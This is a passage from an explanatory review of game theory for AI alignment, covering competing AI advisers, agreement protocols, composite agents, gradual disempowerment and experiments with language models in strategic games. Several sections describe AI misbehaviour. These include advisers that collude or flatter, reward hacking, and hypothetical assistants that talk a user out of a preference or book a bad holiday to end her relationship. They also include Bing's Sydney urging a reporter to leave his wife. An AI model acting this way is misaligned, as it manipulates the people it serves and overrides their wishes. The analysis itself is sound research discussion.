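The experiments first test whether a mix of imperfect advisers can come close to a user's utility. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense, and these ratings stood in for the user's utility. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the prompt, which served as the advisers. The best weighted mix of all 100 had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single adviser (about 31% lower in root mean squared error). In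 a similar test on films, with real people's average ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% (about 46% in root mean squared error). The results were similar when the advisers had distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

A third test compared individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys with the answers of nine language models. The best combination of models with non-negative weights was consistently closer to a person's opinions than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

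These tests measure average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states. A mix can do well on average and still be badly wrong about privacy. In the first test, the same model produced both the user's ratings and the advisers', so the test could not detect a bias that the model has but people don't.

A separate simulation, without language models or people, tested the game in which the user picks one adviser. A program computed equilibria for small tables of utilities, two invented and one based on film ratings, with up to six advisers. The user's utility was usually above the guaranteed minimum and never below it. It sometimes equalled the minimum, so no better general guarantee is possible. In most cases, adding a second adviser significantly raised the user's utility in her worst equilibrium. Collina and colleagues describe their experiments as simple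 and stylised, and call for tests in realistic settings.

### Advisers that collude, share a bias or flatter

In a Nash equilibrium, several providers might still gain by changing their rules together. But because the user's utility is nearly a weighted sum of the advisers' utilities plus a constant, a joint change that leaves no adviser worse off can lower her utility by at most another 2ε.

Side payments remove this protection. Suppose each point of quality earns the quality adviser's maker $100, and each point of cheapness earns the cost adviser's maker $10. If both advisers recommend the luxury car instead of the saloon, the first maker gains $100 and the second loses $70. The first can pay the second $85, so both profit, while the buyer's utility falls from 7 to 4 (ignoring privacy). Such a deal might not need an explicit agreement, since pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high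 together without one.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cites work by economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica on when competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones. Their model lets advisers correlate their messages in any way, which real providers may be unable to do. Collina and colleagues add that commitment to a fixed rule describes today's models well, but may describe AI agents poorly as they remember more and adapt over time. Providers that can react to each other could also punish one that broke a deal.

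Shared bias is a different problem. If every developer aims for the user's utility and misses at random, a plain average of enough AI systems will come close to it. The paper shows that about 2,120 systems are enough for 10 actions, 100 states, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero. If developers all train on ratings from people who overlook the same flaws, adding more systems won't remove the error. In the film experiment, the plain average did worse than the best single adviser, which suggests that the errors did not cancel out. The weighted mix still did much better, so a shared error doesn't always rule out a good mix.

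The model also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears. Advisers can withhold facts but can't sway her with flattery. Suppose flattery from the quality adviser makes any car it recommends seem four points better. If it recommends the luxury car, which is worth 4 to the buyer but now seems worth 8, she chooses that over the other adviser's saloon, and the quality adviser gets 8 instead of 7. Quantal response doesn't cover this case, because it adds noise to her choices but leaves her beliefs correct. Collina and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and want protocols that don't rely on such implausible abilities.

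*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) relaxes the assumption that all advisers observe the same truth. It proves that a user who commits to a suitable randomised rule for acting can make truthful advice an equilibrium and still get the highest possible payoff. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the competition model to many users with different goals, and finds that providers who tailor their conversations have to reveal everything to win each user.

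### Talking until both sides agree

An older line of theory is about whether two sides that report their beliefs honestly will agree. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior, update their beliefs correctly, and have common knowledge of their current estimates, then those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, with probability 1 − δ, two such people's estimates are within ε of each other after they exchange a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ), however complicated the evidence is.

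Few people or programs can update their beliefs perfectly, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only a form of calibration instead. Suppose a doctor and a predictive model take turns estimating each patient's chance of recovery. The model is calibrated in this sense if 70% of patients recover among all the cases where the doctor has just estimated 60% and the model then estimates 70%. The doctor must meet the same standard. Perfect reasoners with a correct prior meet it automatically, but much simpler forecasters can too, and the paper gives an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that does.

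If the doctor and the AI are both calibrated, then over a long series of patients they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, except for a fraction δ of patients. Each round of disagreement makes their predictions more accurate, and the number of such rounds is limited because the error can't fall below zero. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If they exchange only recommended treatments, and stop when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than their own, the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. The conversion can't calibrate the doctor, so the guarantee depends on how well she judges her own uncertainty.

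Two parties can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, each party sees a different one, and both estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50% and agree immediately, although together they know the answer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* excludes such cases from its result about exchanging estimates by assuming that each side's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's.

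### Agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. A task has up to D possible states, and each objective assigns every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

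Aumann and Aaronson assumed a common prior. Nayebi lets the agents start with different priors and has them talk until they can construct a common one. According to Nayebi's comparison, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* also works without a common prior and for agents with limited computation, but it covers only one objective and proves no lower bounds.

Under his main lower bound, any method of communication needs at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits in some cases. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

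The bound is small for moderate numbers of objectives and agents. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, ten objectives, three agents and ε = 0.01 give about 600 bits. With the other values unchanged, a million objectives give about 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes. The bound becomes prohibitively large if every combination of, say, 50 yes-or-no facts about a situation needs its own objective, because there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

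For a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit changes beliefs only gradually, the communication required also grows with the number of states and the distance between the agents' priors. Nayebi shows that agreement is always possible in his model by giving a protocol that needs at most on the order of M N²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

Agents with limited computation have to estimate expected values by sampling, and the time his protocol needs then grows exponentially with the number of states. He gives an example with two agents, a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 0.5. If their conversation must be hard for an observer to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners, his protocol's upper bound on the number of steps is roughly a 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros. A better protocol might need far fewer.

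A separate lower bound concerns rare events. If two agents' priors differ only about a state with a probability of one in a million, a protocol based on this kind of sampling may need about a million samples. A thousand random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of including that state. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are very many states. The proof shows that tests will miss some states, but not that an AI system would find and exploit them. He recommends concentrating tests on the situations where failure would do the most harm.

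He deliberately chose ideal agents because if agreement is hard for them, it can be even harder with noise, limited reasoning and dishonesty. But his lower bounds describe the hardest cases. They prove that some sets of objectives are hard to agree on, but don't establish whether human values are one of those sets.

### Goals that nobody can list

Nayebi advises against trying to list all human values. In a post about his work, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, he suggests agreeing on a few objectives for each use, since a coding assistant, for example, mainly has to write good code. He would add a small universal set based on corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. He also considers the number of objectives a bigger obstacle than the number of agents, because AI systems needn't agree with each other as long as they agree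 with us.

One reader asked Nayebi to add a rule against killing everyone, and he answered that it would fit under an existing term that penalises irreversible actions. A short list has to cover many such cases through general terms, and someone has to check that those terms do cover them.

Another reader suggested that a language model could learn most human values from its training text, so people would only need to point to them. Nayebi replied that constructing the pointer already requires the same information. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. This seems a good answer to the main lower bound, which counts bits regardless of their source. At 60 bits per objective, 10¹⁵ bits would cover about 17 trillion objectives, though nobody knows how much of the text is informative about values.

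The car buyer can benefit from competition among advisers without listing everything she values. She never has to say that she cares about privacy, provided that some adviser cares about it and she can recognise a better result. But anyone who wants to check whether the available advisers meet the condition needs to know her utility, including the parts she can't put into words. Collina and colleagues leave open how to do this check, and which regulations or incentives would lead providers to try to meet the condition.

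## People and groups as agents made of parts

So far, each buyer, seller and adviser has had a single utility function. But the seller may be a company whose sales team and repair shop want different things, and the buyer may be torn between saving money and driving something nicer. Both are composite agents, whose parts we can also describe as agents. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), Kulveit and Gavenčiak write that game theory covers "horizontal" relations between agents on one level, such as two people or two companies. They know of no equally good theory of the "vertical" relations between a composite agent and its parts.

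A company wants its employees to be loyal to the company, while a team inside it wants them to be loyal to the team. A modeller could treat the company, the team and an employee as three players in a game. This would leave out that the company and the team can act only through their employees, including this one.

A movement that makes its followers less independent is even harder to model. Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 5 and a rally at 2. After a year in the movement, she values them at 0 and 9. She now gets 9 from each evening instead of 5 and says she is happy, so by her utility function she is better off. Kulveit told Filan that this is why cults are difficult to describe with utilities. The members approve of what they do and want what the group wants, yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to it. He contrasted this with a family that works well, where belonging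 makes each member more capable.

Only some groups are agents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit asks whether attributing beliefs and goals to a group helps predict its behaviour, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Doing so usually helps with a company but not with a crowd in a shopping centre. A composite agent, such as a university's tea appreciation society, can also be weaker than its parts. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory explanation for why groups differ in this way.

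One reader of the post suggested a stricter test, under which a group counts as an agent if some utility function would make its joint choice the single best option. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player counts as an agent, because each may have a good reason to toss, such as a belief that the other would exploit any predictable choice. The pair doesn't count as one, because whatever it valued, some fixed combination of heads and tails would be at least as good as tossing.

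### A person with three conflicting wants

A single person can also be a composite agent. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Kulveit and Rose Hadshar describe a person as a set of parts with different wants, a picture of the world that the parts share, and a rule that combines their wants into actions. The car buyer from the previous section cared about cost, quality and privacy. If we treat each concern as a part, and assume that the hatchback collects slightly less data than the saloon, the parts rank three of her cars like this:

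| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A (hatchback) | B (saloon) | C (old estate) |
| Quality | B (saloon) | C (old estate) | A (hatchback) |
| Privacy | C (old estate) | A (hatchback) | B (saloon) |

If the parts decide by majority vote, car A beats car B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The instruction "Do what she wants" then has no single meaning. If she compares two cars and then compares the winner with the third, the car left out of the first comparison always wins. An assistant that chooses the order in which she sees the cars can therefore get her to buy any of them.

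A reward model that gives each car a single score wouldn't reveal the problem. If each choice in this circle appears equally often in the training data, the model will give all three cars the same score, as if she didn't care which she got.

The numerical scores from the previous section do give an answer, but it depends on the weights. The estate car comes first with equal weights, the saloon if cost counts double, and the hatchback if cost counts eight times as much. Someone has to decide how a point of cheapness compares with a point of privacy, and the parts' rankings don't determine that.

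Kulveit and Hadshar say "what she wants" could mean three things: whatever her own rule produces, what the individual parts want, or the result of a Pareto-optimal rule, which never passes up a change that would help one part without hurting another. The last doesn't help choose among the three cars, because switching from any one to another hurts some part.

### An incentive to change the person

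Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought that, under some definitions of alignment, an AI system that appeared aligned would probably gain from making its principal more consistent. They considered this pressure on people potentially dangerous.

The car buyer example shows how the incentive could arise. Suppose developers reward the buyer's assistant if, after the purchase, no majority of her parts would rather have a different car. At first the assistant can't succeed, because whichever car it buys, two of her three parts prefer some other car. But if it persuades her to stop caring about privacy, which the developers never asked it to do, only cost and quality remain. Both prefer the saloon to the estate car, and they split evenly between the saloon and the hatchback, so the assistant can buy the saloon and get the reward.

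The assistant's incentive to talk the user out of a preference depends on when she gives her verdict. If the developers judge the purchase by the preferences she had when she made the request, the assistant gains nothing by talking her out of one. Ratings that users give afterwards don't remove this incentive. Kulveit and Gavenčiak described the danger as plausible but didn't offer a proof or an experiment.

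### Ways of aligning with an inconsistent person

The simplest assistant acts on whatever the person's own decision rule produces. This neglects the parts of her that lose the vote, and a clever assistant may learn how the vote works and influence it. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to make them more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the person's attention, so the assistant makes them care less about those things. It may understand that they don't really want this, but it does what they asked.

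An assistant could instead learn what each part wants and combine them better than the person does, perhaps with a fairer bargaining scheme or much more thinking time. But this could override the person's own way of deciding. In another of their examples, a woman asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner debates, concludes that she would eventually want to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

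Developers can also train a large model on everything about a person and let it work out how to represent her wants, beliefs and way of deciding. Kulveit and Hadshar think that language models already do something similar, and that this happens by default when developers ignore the problem. This becomes difficult as the model gets more capable, because some wants are easier to compute than others. A program can read a car's price instantly, but judging whether she will still like the car in five years takes much more computation. Nobody knows whether the balance between such wants would stay the same in a more capable model, or whether it should.

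Kulveit and Hadshar use a famous failure to show how much depends on the definition of alignment. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, which the conversation gave him. Microsoft wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that if nobody specifies how to settle such conflicts, almost any behaviour will count as aligned under some definition. They don't claim that Sydney was cleverly serving anyone. They interpret the conversation with hindsight, so it illustrates the ambiguity but doesn't explain why the chatbot behaved that way.

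Asking people how they would like their conflicts settled only helps a little, since those wishes can conflict too. Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about parties who share a machine but have different beliefs. Any Pareto-optimal policy must, over time, favour the party that better predicts what the machine observes. Suppose two parts of the car buyer start with equal weight, and one expects 80% of sellers to be honest while the other expects 50%. If eight of the first ten sellers are honest, the first part's weight rises to 87%. Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel. A part that spends its limited effort working out what it values has less left for prediction, so it would gradually lose its say.

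They are less critical of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It at least addresses the problem, but nobody has turned it into something a developer could train a model on. One reader preferred that AI systems follow instructions and avoid damage instead of learning values. Another replied that people already disagree about what counts as damage, for instance whether uploading someone's mind to a computer would kill them.

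### What a theory of composite agents should deliver

Kulveit hopes for a theory that does for vertical relations what game theory did for conflict and cooperation, which people had discussed for centuries without the mathematics. *Hierarchical Agency* sets three requirements:

- The theory should describe wholes and parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company can be part of an industry just as an employee is part of a company. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
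- It should be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels, different beliefs at different levels, and a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense.
- Its objects should have something like intentions. It should be possible to write down that a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

His most ambitious hope is to express kindness mathematically. Some people suppress the parts of themselves that they dislike, as a dictator suppresses opponents, while others look for arrangements that every part can trust. A mathematical theory of this difference might also let developers specify how an AI system should treat a person's conflicting wants as they change.

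One reader doubted that researchers should aim for a single formalism, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining several partial tools. Kulveit replied that mathematics matters more here, because developers need a specification of how values may change that still holds as AI systems become more intelligent. This explains why he wants a single formalism, but it doesn't show that one exists. *Aligning what?*, part of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on this and related ideas.

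### Social choice and markets

Social choice theory, which studies rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision, explains the car buyer's trouble. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking has at least one of three serious flaws: it can ignore a unanimous preference, it can let a third option affect how the group ranks two others, or it makes one member a dictator.

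But the theory describes only how the members determine the result. It has no natural way to represent a group that wants to change its members. Kulveit and Hadshar add that the work they know of usually assumes that everyone shares the same picture of the world, and that it neglects bounded rationality and changing preferences.

A market and its traders influence each other. Traders set the prices, and prices determine which traders will have enough money to affect the market later. Kulveit considers markets the best existing model of this two-way influence, but too narrow, because a market can influence its traders only through gains and losses. If the parts of a mind had to use computation to gain influence, values that take little computation would tend to win. Filan pointed out that one model of a mind as an auction avoids part of this problem by giving every bidder a regular allowance,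 so that even an unlucky one can eventually bid again. However, someone outside the market has to set that allowance, and the result depends on its size.

### Free energy for coalitions

Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues try to connect individuals and groups in two papers from 2026, *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* and *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation*. Free-energy equilibria assign a free energy to each agent, whereas these papers assign one to a probability distribution over coalitions, the possible subsets of agents. The value v(C) of a coalition C is the largest total utility that its members can get by coordinating. The distribution with the best trade-off between value and randomness is

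P(C) = exp(βv(C)) / Z

This result is correct, but it is the softmax rule from the single-agent model, with a uniform default and coalitions as the options.

The papers also use an established method to measure what a group adds. Suppose a designer alone produces 1 unit, an engineer alone produces 2, and the two together produce 5. The 2 extra units they produce by cooperating are the pair's Harsanyi dividend. Splitting this dividend equally gives the designer a total of 2 and the engineer a total of 3. These totals are their Shapley values, a standard measure of each member's contribution. The calculation is exact, but it requires the value of every possible coalition, and 20 agents can form about a million.

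The main new claim is that drawing a coalition from this distribution and having its members play their best joint plan gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. According to the second paper, no player among N can gain more than N ln 2 / β by deviating. The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The pair's best total is 6, so at β = 10 the rule almost always selects the pair, and both cooperate. By the theorem, neither can gain more than 0.14 by deviating, but a player who defects gains 2. The proof limits the change in the coalitions' average total and then treats this as a limit on one player's gain. In this game, the defector gains even though the total falls from 6 to 5.

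Another theorem concerns how precisely each agent observes its surroundings. Bouchaffra and colleagues predict that an agent contributes most at a medium precision, because a very precise agent relies too much on its own view. For the theorem, they assume this pattern and that each agent's contribution depends only on its own precision. They conclude that when every agent has the precision at which it contributes most, a small change in any one agent's precision barely changes the collective free energy. In the introduction, they also say that the free energy is then at its minimum and that the group organises itself into full cooperation. But in the proof, free energy equals the sum of the contributions plus a constant, which would put it at a maximum. They later acknowledge that they haven't proved that groups move towards this point.

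The evidence for a medium optimum is also weak. The first paper reports it for neurons, fish and learning agents, but all three are simulations. In the neuron model, Bouchaffra and colleagues added a penalty for high precision, whose form they settled on "after tuning". Without the penalty, a contribution would always rise with precision. The printed formula puts the peak at a precision of about 3.2, but the paper reports 0.71.

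The second paper uses recorded paths of vehicles at two Swiss roundabouts, with artificial noise added to their positions. It reports a peak at about 4.1. But in the same prediction task, the new method for adjusting precision did no better than fixed precisions of 2 and 5, so too much precision seems to do little harm. In a separate driving simulation, which ran five times, the new method beat a precision of 5.

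Even with better proofs, the theory wouldn't meet Kulveit's requirements. It defines a coalition's goal as the sum of its members' utilities, so a coalition can't want anything that its members don't. The theory therefore can't describe a company that wants more loyal staff. After a movement converts its followers, their total utility is high, which counts as a success under the theory.

### When institutions no longer need people

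Companies already do some of their thinking in spreadsheets rather than in people's heads. Kulveit told Filan that a company could gradually move more of this thinking onto AI systems and keep pursuing its goals, while the people in it lost influence. He believes companies and states treat people well partly because they depend on them.

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could be disempowered without a sudden jump in AI abilities or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. The philosopher Petr Jedlička summarises the process they expect in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). People would lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI-generated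 content would reshape culture, and states could govern effectively without democratic participation. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and the change would be practically irreversible.

Kulveit compares this with countries that are rich in oil or diamonds. A government that can fund itself from natural resources needs its citizens less, so they have less bargaining power, and he expects such countries to be less democratic on average. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are democracies with great natural wealth. Kulveit answered that countries like these typically had decent institutions before they gained that wealth, and that a few exceptions don't refute an average tendency.

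This defence is reasonable, but it also offers some hope, since today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before advanced AI arrives. But the comparison may be too optimistic, because although oil pays for Norway's government, Norwegians still have to staff the ministries, the police and the army. AI systems might also do those jobs.

A different objection is that if each AI system faithfully serves its user, shareholders and voters will have excellent advisers to warn them when an institution turns against them. They could then replace its managers or take it to court. But this works only if people listen to the warnings and still have the power to act on them.

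Jedlička argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out opposition. In his view, people interpret new technology, organise for or against it and sometimes reverse its course, so a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without a major conflict. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause abrupt social change, possibly before the technology arrives. His historical examples illustrate these mechanisms but don't measure how strong they would be, and he doesn't claim that the conflicts would end well.

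One reply, based on Kulveit's argument about bargaining power, is that opposition is most likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on people. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to take their protests seriously. If AI systems did most of the work, the same strikes and protests would hurt companies and governments much less. Jedlička's point about anticipation gives some reason to expect opposition to start in time.

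## Experiments in which only language models take part

Researchers test how language models reason by giving them games that economists have used with people for decades. Although the models learn from text that people wrote, their limits in reasoning often differ from people's. Some can follow a chain of "she thinks that I think" further than people usually do, yet draw wrong conclusions about an opponent from its past moves or play differently when someone rewords the rules.

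### Guessing two-thirds of the average

One standard test is a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. One step of reasoning leads to 33, two steps to 22, and endless steps to the Nash equilibrium of 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in 1995, students guessed 36.7 on average. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports an average of 36.56 for a new group of people, while the experiment it revisits found 43.93, so the human benchmark varies between groups.

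In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models this game and 15 variants of it from published experiments. Each model answered every variant 50 times, in separate requests that did not include its earlier answers. The request described the opponents, for instance as undergraduates, and described the model as having the same skills and education. The experimenters repeated the test with two rewordings, one that used synonyms and one that presented the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. The table shows the models' average guesses in Nagel's version with 18 players, where people averaged 36.7.

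| Model | Original wording | Synonyms | Television show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

With the original wording, all five models guessed lower than the students, and the mean of the models' averages was 15.6. Alekseenko and colleagues call this more sophisticated play because it is closer to the Nash equilibrium, but a guess closer to the equilibrium isn't always closer to the winning number. If 17 students guess 36.7 on average and the model guesses 22, two-thirds of the overall average is 24, so the two GPT models came within two points of the winning number. Llama 4 Maverick's average was 20 points too low, a bigger miss than the average student's, which was 12 points too high.

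The rewordings hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4, but synonyms moved GPT-4o mini most of the way to the human average. The five models ranked in the same order in all three versions. A ranking of models may therefore be less sensitive to wording than a claim about how much any one model differs from people.

The models also adjusted to their opponents. Some variants described the other players as having high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. With two-thirds as the target, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 on average against high scorers and 24.9 against low scorers, and the other four models also guessed lower against high scorers. However, the prompt also described the model as having the same abilities as its opponents. The model may therefore have guessed lower because of what it expected of the others or because it was acting the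 part of a clever player.

When only two people play, the lower number always wins. For example, if the guesses are 30 and 40, two-thirds of the average is 23.3, which is closer to 30. A guess of 0 can therefore never lose. In the original experiments, only 10% of students and 37% of an audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0. The experimenters used GPT-4o to classify the explanations in the models' 500 answers, and it identified none that explained why 0 is safe. Yet Llama 4 Maverick usually guessed 0 against the conference audience, and its average guess was 0.9.

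### The same guesses from different reasoning

Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of five sizes. The average guess was 53.0 for the smallest, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 17.7 for the largest, with 405 billion. Two sizes in between averaged 38.7 and 34.1, both within three points of the students' average. Someone who looked only at averages might use either model in place of people in an experiment.

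Matching the whole spread of human guesses is a stricter test, but a model could pass it without reasoning as people do. Suppose half of a group always reasons one step and guesses 33, and the other half always reasons two steps and guesses 22. A model that picks one of these numbers at random matches the group perfectly. But each person would probably repeat her guess tomorrow, and the model might not. The model might also respond differently if someone announced that all the other players were going to say 30. People who had worked out their guesses would now say about 20, but a model that had only learned which answers are common might still say 33 or 22.

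Teo (2026) looked for such differences in Qwen 2.5, an older family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, is a single-author working draft. At each model size, the guesses clustered on one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, widened the cluster but did not create new ones. Pooling models with different settings raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. However, the variety in such a pool comes from the researcher's choice of settings, whereas in a real group it comes from differences between people.

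Individual guesses were hard to interpret too. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. If it started reasoning from 50, it took less than one full step. But 44.44 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from 100. The model with three billion parameters guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters in four bits each, 44.5 with eight bits and 39.2 with sixteen. The four-bit guess is the closest to the equilibrium of 0, but rounding the parameters would not have improved the model's understanding of game theory.

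Teo's second game was a public goods game, a social dilemma for four players over ten rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everybody contributes everything, but with only 20 if nobody contributes. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less, and in this game their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions from models of every size rose slightly, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. No combination of settings reproduced the human decline.

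Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and keep to it without learning from what the others do. Yet the largest model responded when Teo told it what the others would give on average. For each extra token in that average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate if others do. Perhaps contributions didn't decline because the models had no free riders to react to. In groups of people, some free-ride and the others give less when they notice, but four copies of the same model are less likely to include a free rider. Groups that mixed different models, or a model and a few scripted free riders, would show which explanation is right.

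### Up to ten steps of reasoning

Many games can't be used to measure how deeply a player reasons, because players at different levels of reasoning choose the same action. Suppose two players must divide some items and get nothing if their demands overlap. A level-0 player demands certain items, a level-1 player demands the rest, and a level-2 player demands the first set again, so an observer can't tell levels 0 and 2 apart. Familiar games have another drawback, since models have probably read about them in training.

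Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which every level up to at least the ninth has its own action. In one of them, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player gets 24 more for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 more for naming exactly 1 less. A level-0 player names 70, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player names 68, the best reply to 70, which yields 92. A level-2 player names 66, the best reply to 68. Each further level names 2 less, down to 50 at level 10. The other games were an auction in which both bidders pay, a bargaining game in which players demand amounts from 1 to 20, and a game for five players in a ring.

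Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro played against opponents whose level of reasoning ranged from 0 to 9. The instructions described the opponent's level in half of the experiment, and the model had to infer it from 30 past moves in the other half. The opponent chose those moves by the softmax rule, so they included some mistakes. The table gives the lowest and highest share of exactly correct answers among the four models for the most precise opponents.

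| Game | Model knows the opponent's level | Model sees 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring of five | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the opponent's level was described, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer at least 71% of the time in every game. Experiments with people find reasoning depths of at most about four. The low figures in the first column all belong to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to stop one level short from level 5 onwards. Zhang and Sarkar found that it calculated each best reply correctly but took too few steps. The instructions also switched at level 5 from describing the opponent in everyday words to stating its level as a number, so the model may have misread the number rather than reached a limit on its reasoning.

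Inferring the level of reasoning from past moves was much harder in the auction and the bargaining game. Most answers in the auction were only one level off, but in the bargaining game, accepting answers one level off barely raised accuracy, so the models had misunderstood more than the exact depth. This is the more worrying weakness for assistants that negotiate, because in a car sale, for example, the buyer's assistant isn't told how deeply the seller's assistant reasons and has to infer it from the offers.

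The models were right more often when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of those cases and 19% of the others. But its reasoning mentioned the opponent's expectations in only 6% of cases, and these may have been mostly games that were easier for it.

### Which models cooperate

A literature review in Teo's draft describes a shift in how models handle social dilemmas. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that a capable model did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which rewards self-interest, but badly in a game where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length contribute less in public goods games than models without such training. These results could be read as showing that better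 reasoning makes models more selfish.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, repeated for ten rounds. The instructions stated the number of rounds, listed all earlier moves, and used neutral letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game only once.

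This comparison includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without extended reasoning before it answers. Turning on extended reasoning changed cooperation by no more than two percentage points in either model. So extended reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation, and the earlier finding may depend on how a company trains its reasoning models. Affonso reports that which company developed a model explained more of the differences in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did.

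Cooperation can rise or fall between successive models from one company. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 of Google's Flash model to 56.8% for version 3. Affonso warns firms about upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, and the warning is sound because a purchasing assistant that changes this much can suddenly spoil a relationship with a supplier. However, Affonso's claim that the newer model defects 33 times as often is wrong, since the share of defections rises from about 50% to 94%.

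The companies' models also responded differently to their opponents:

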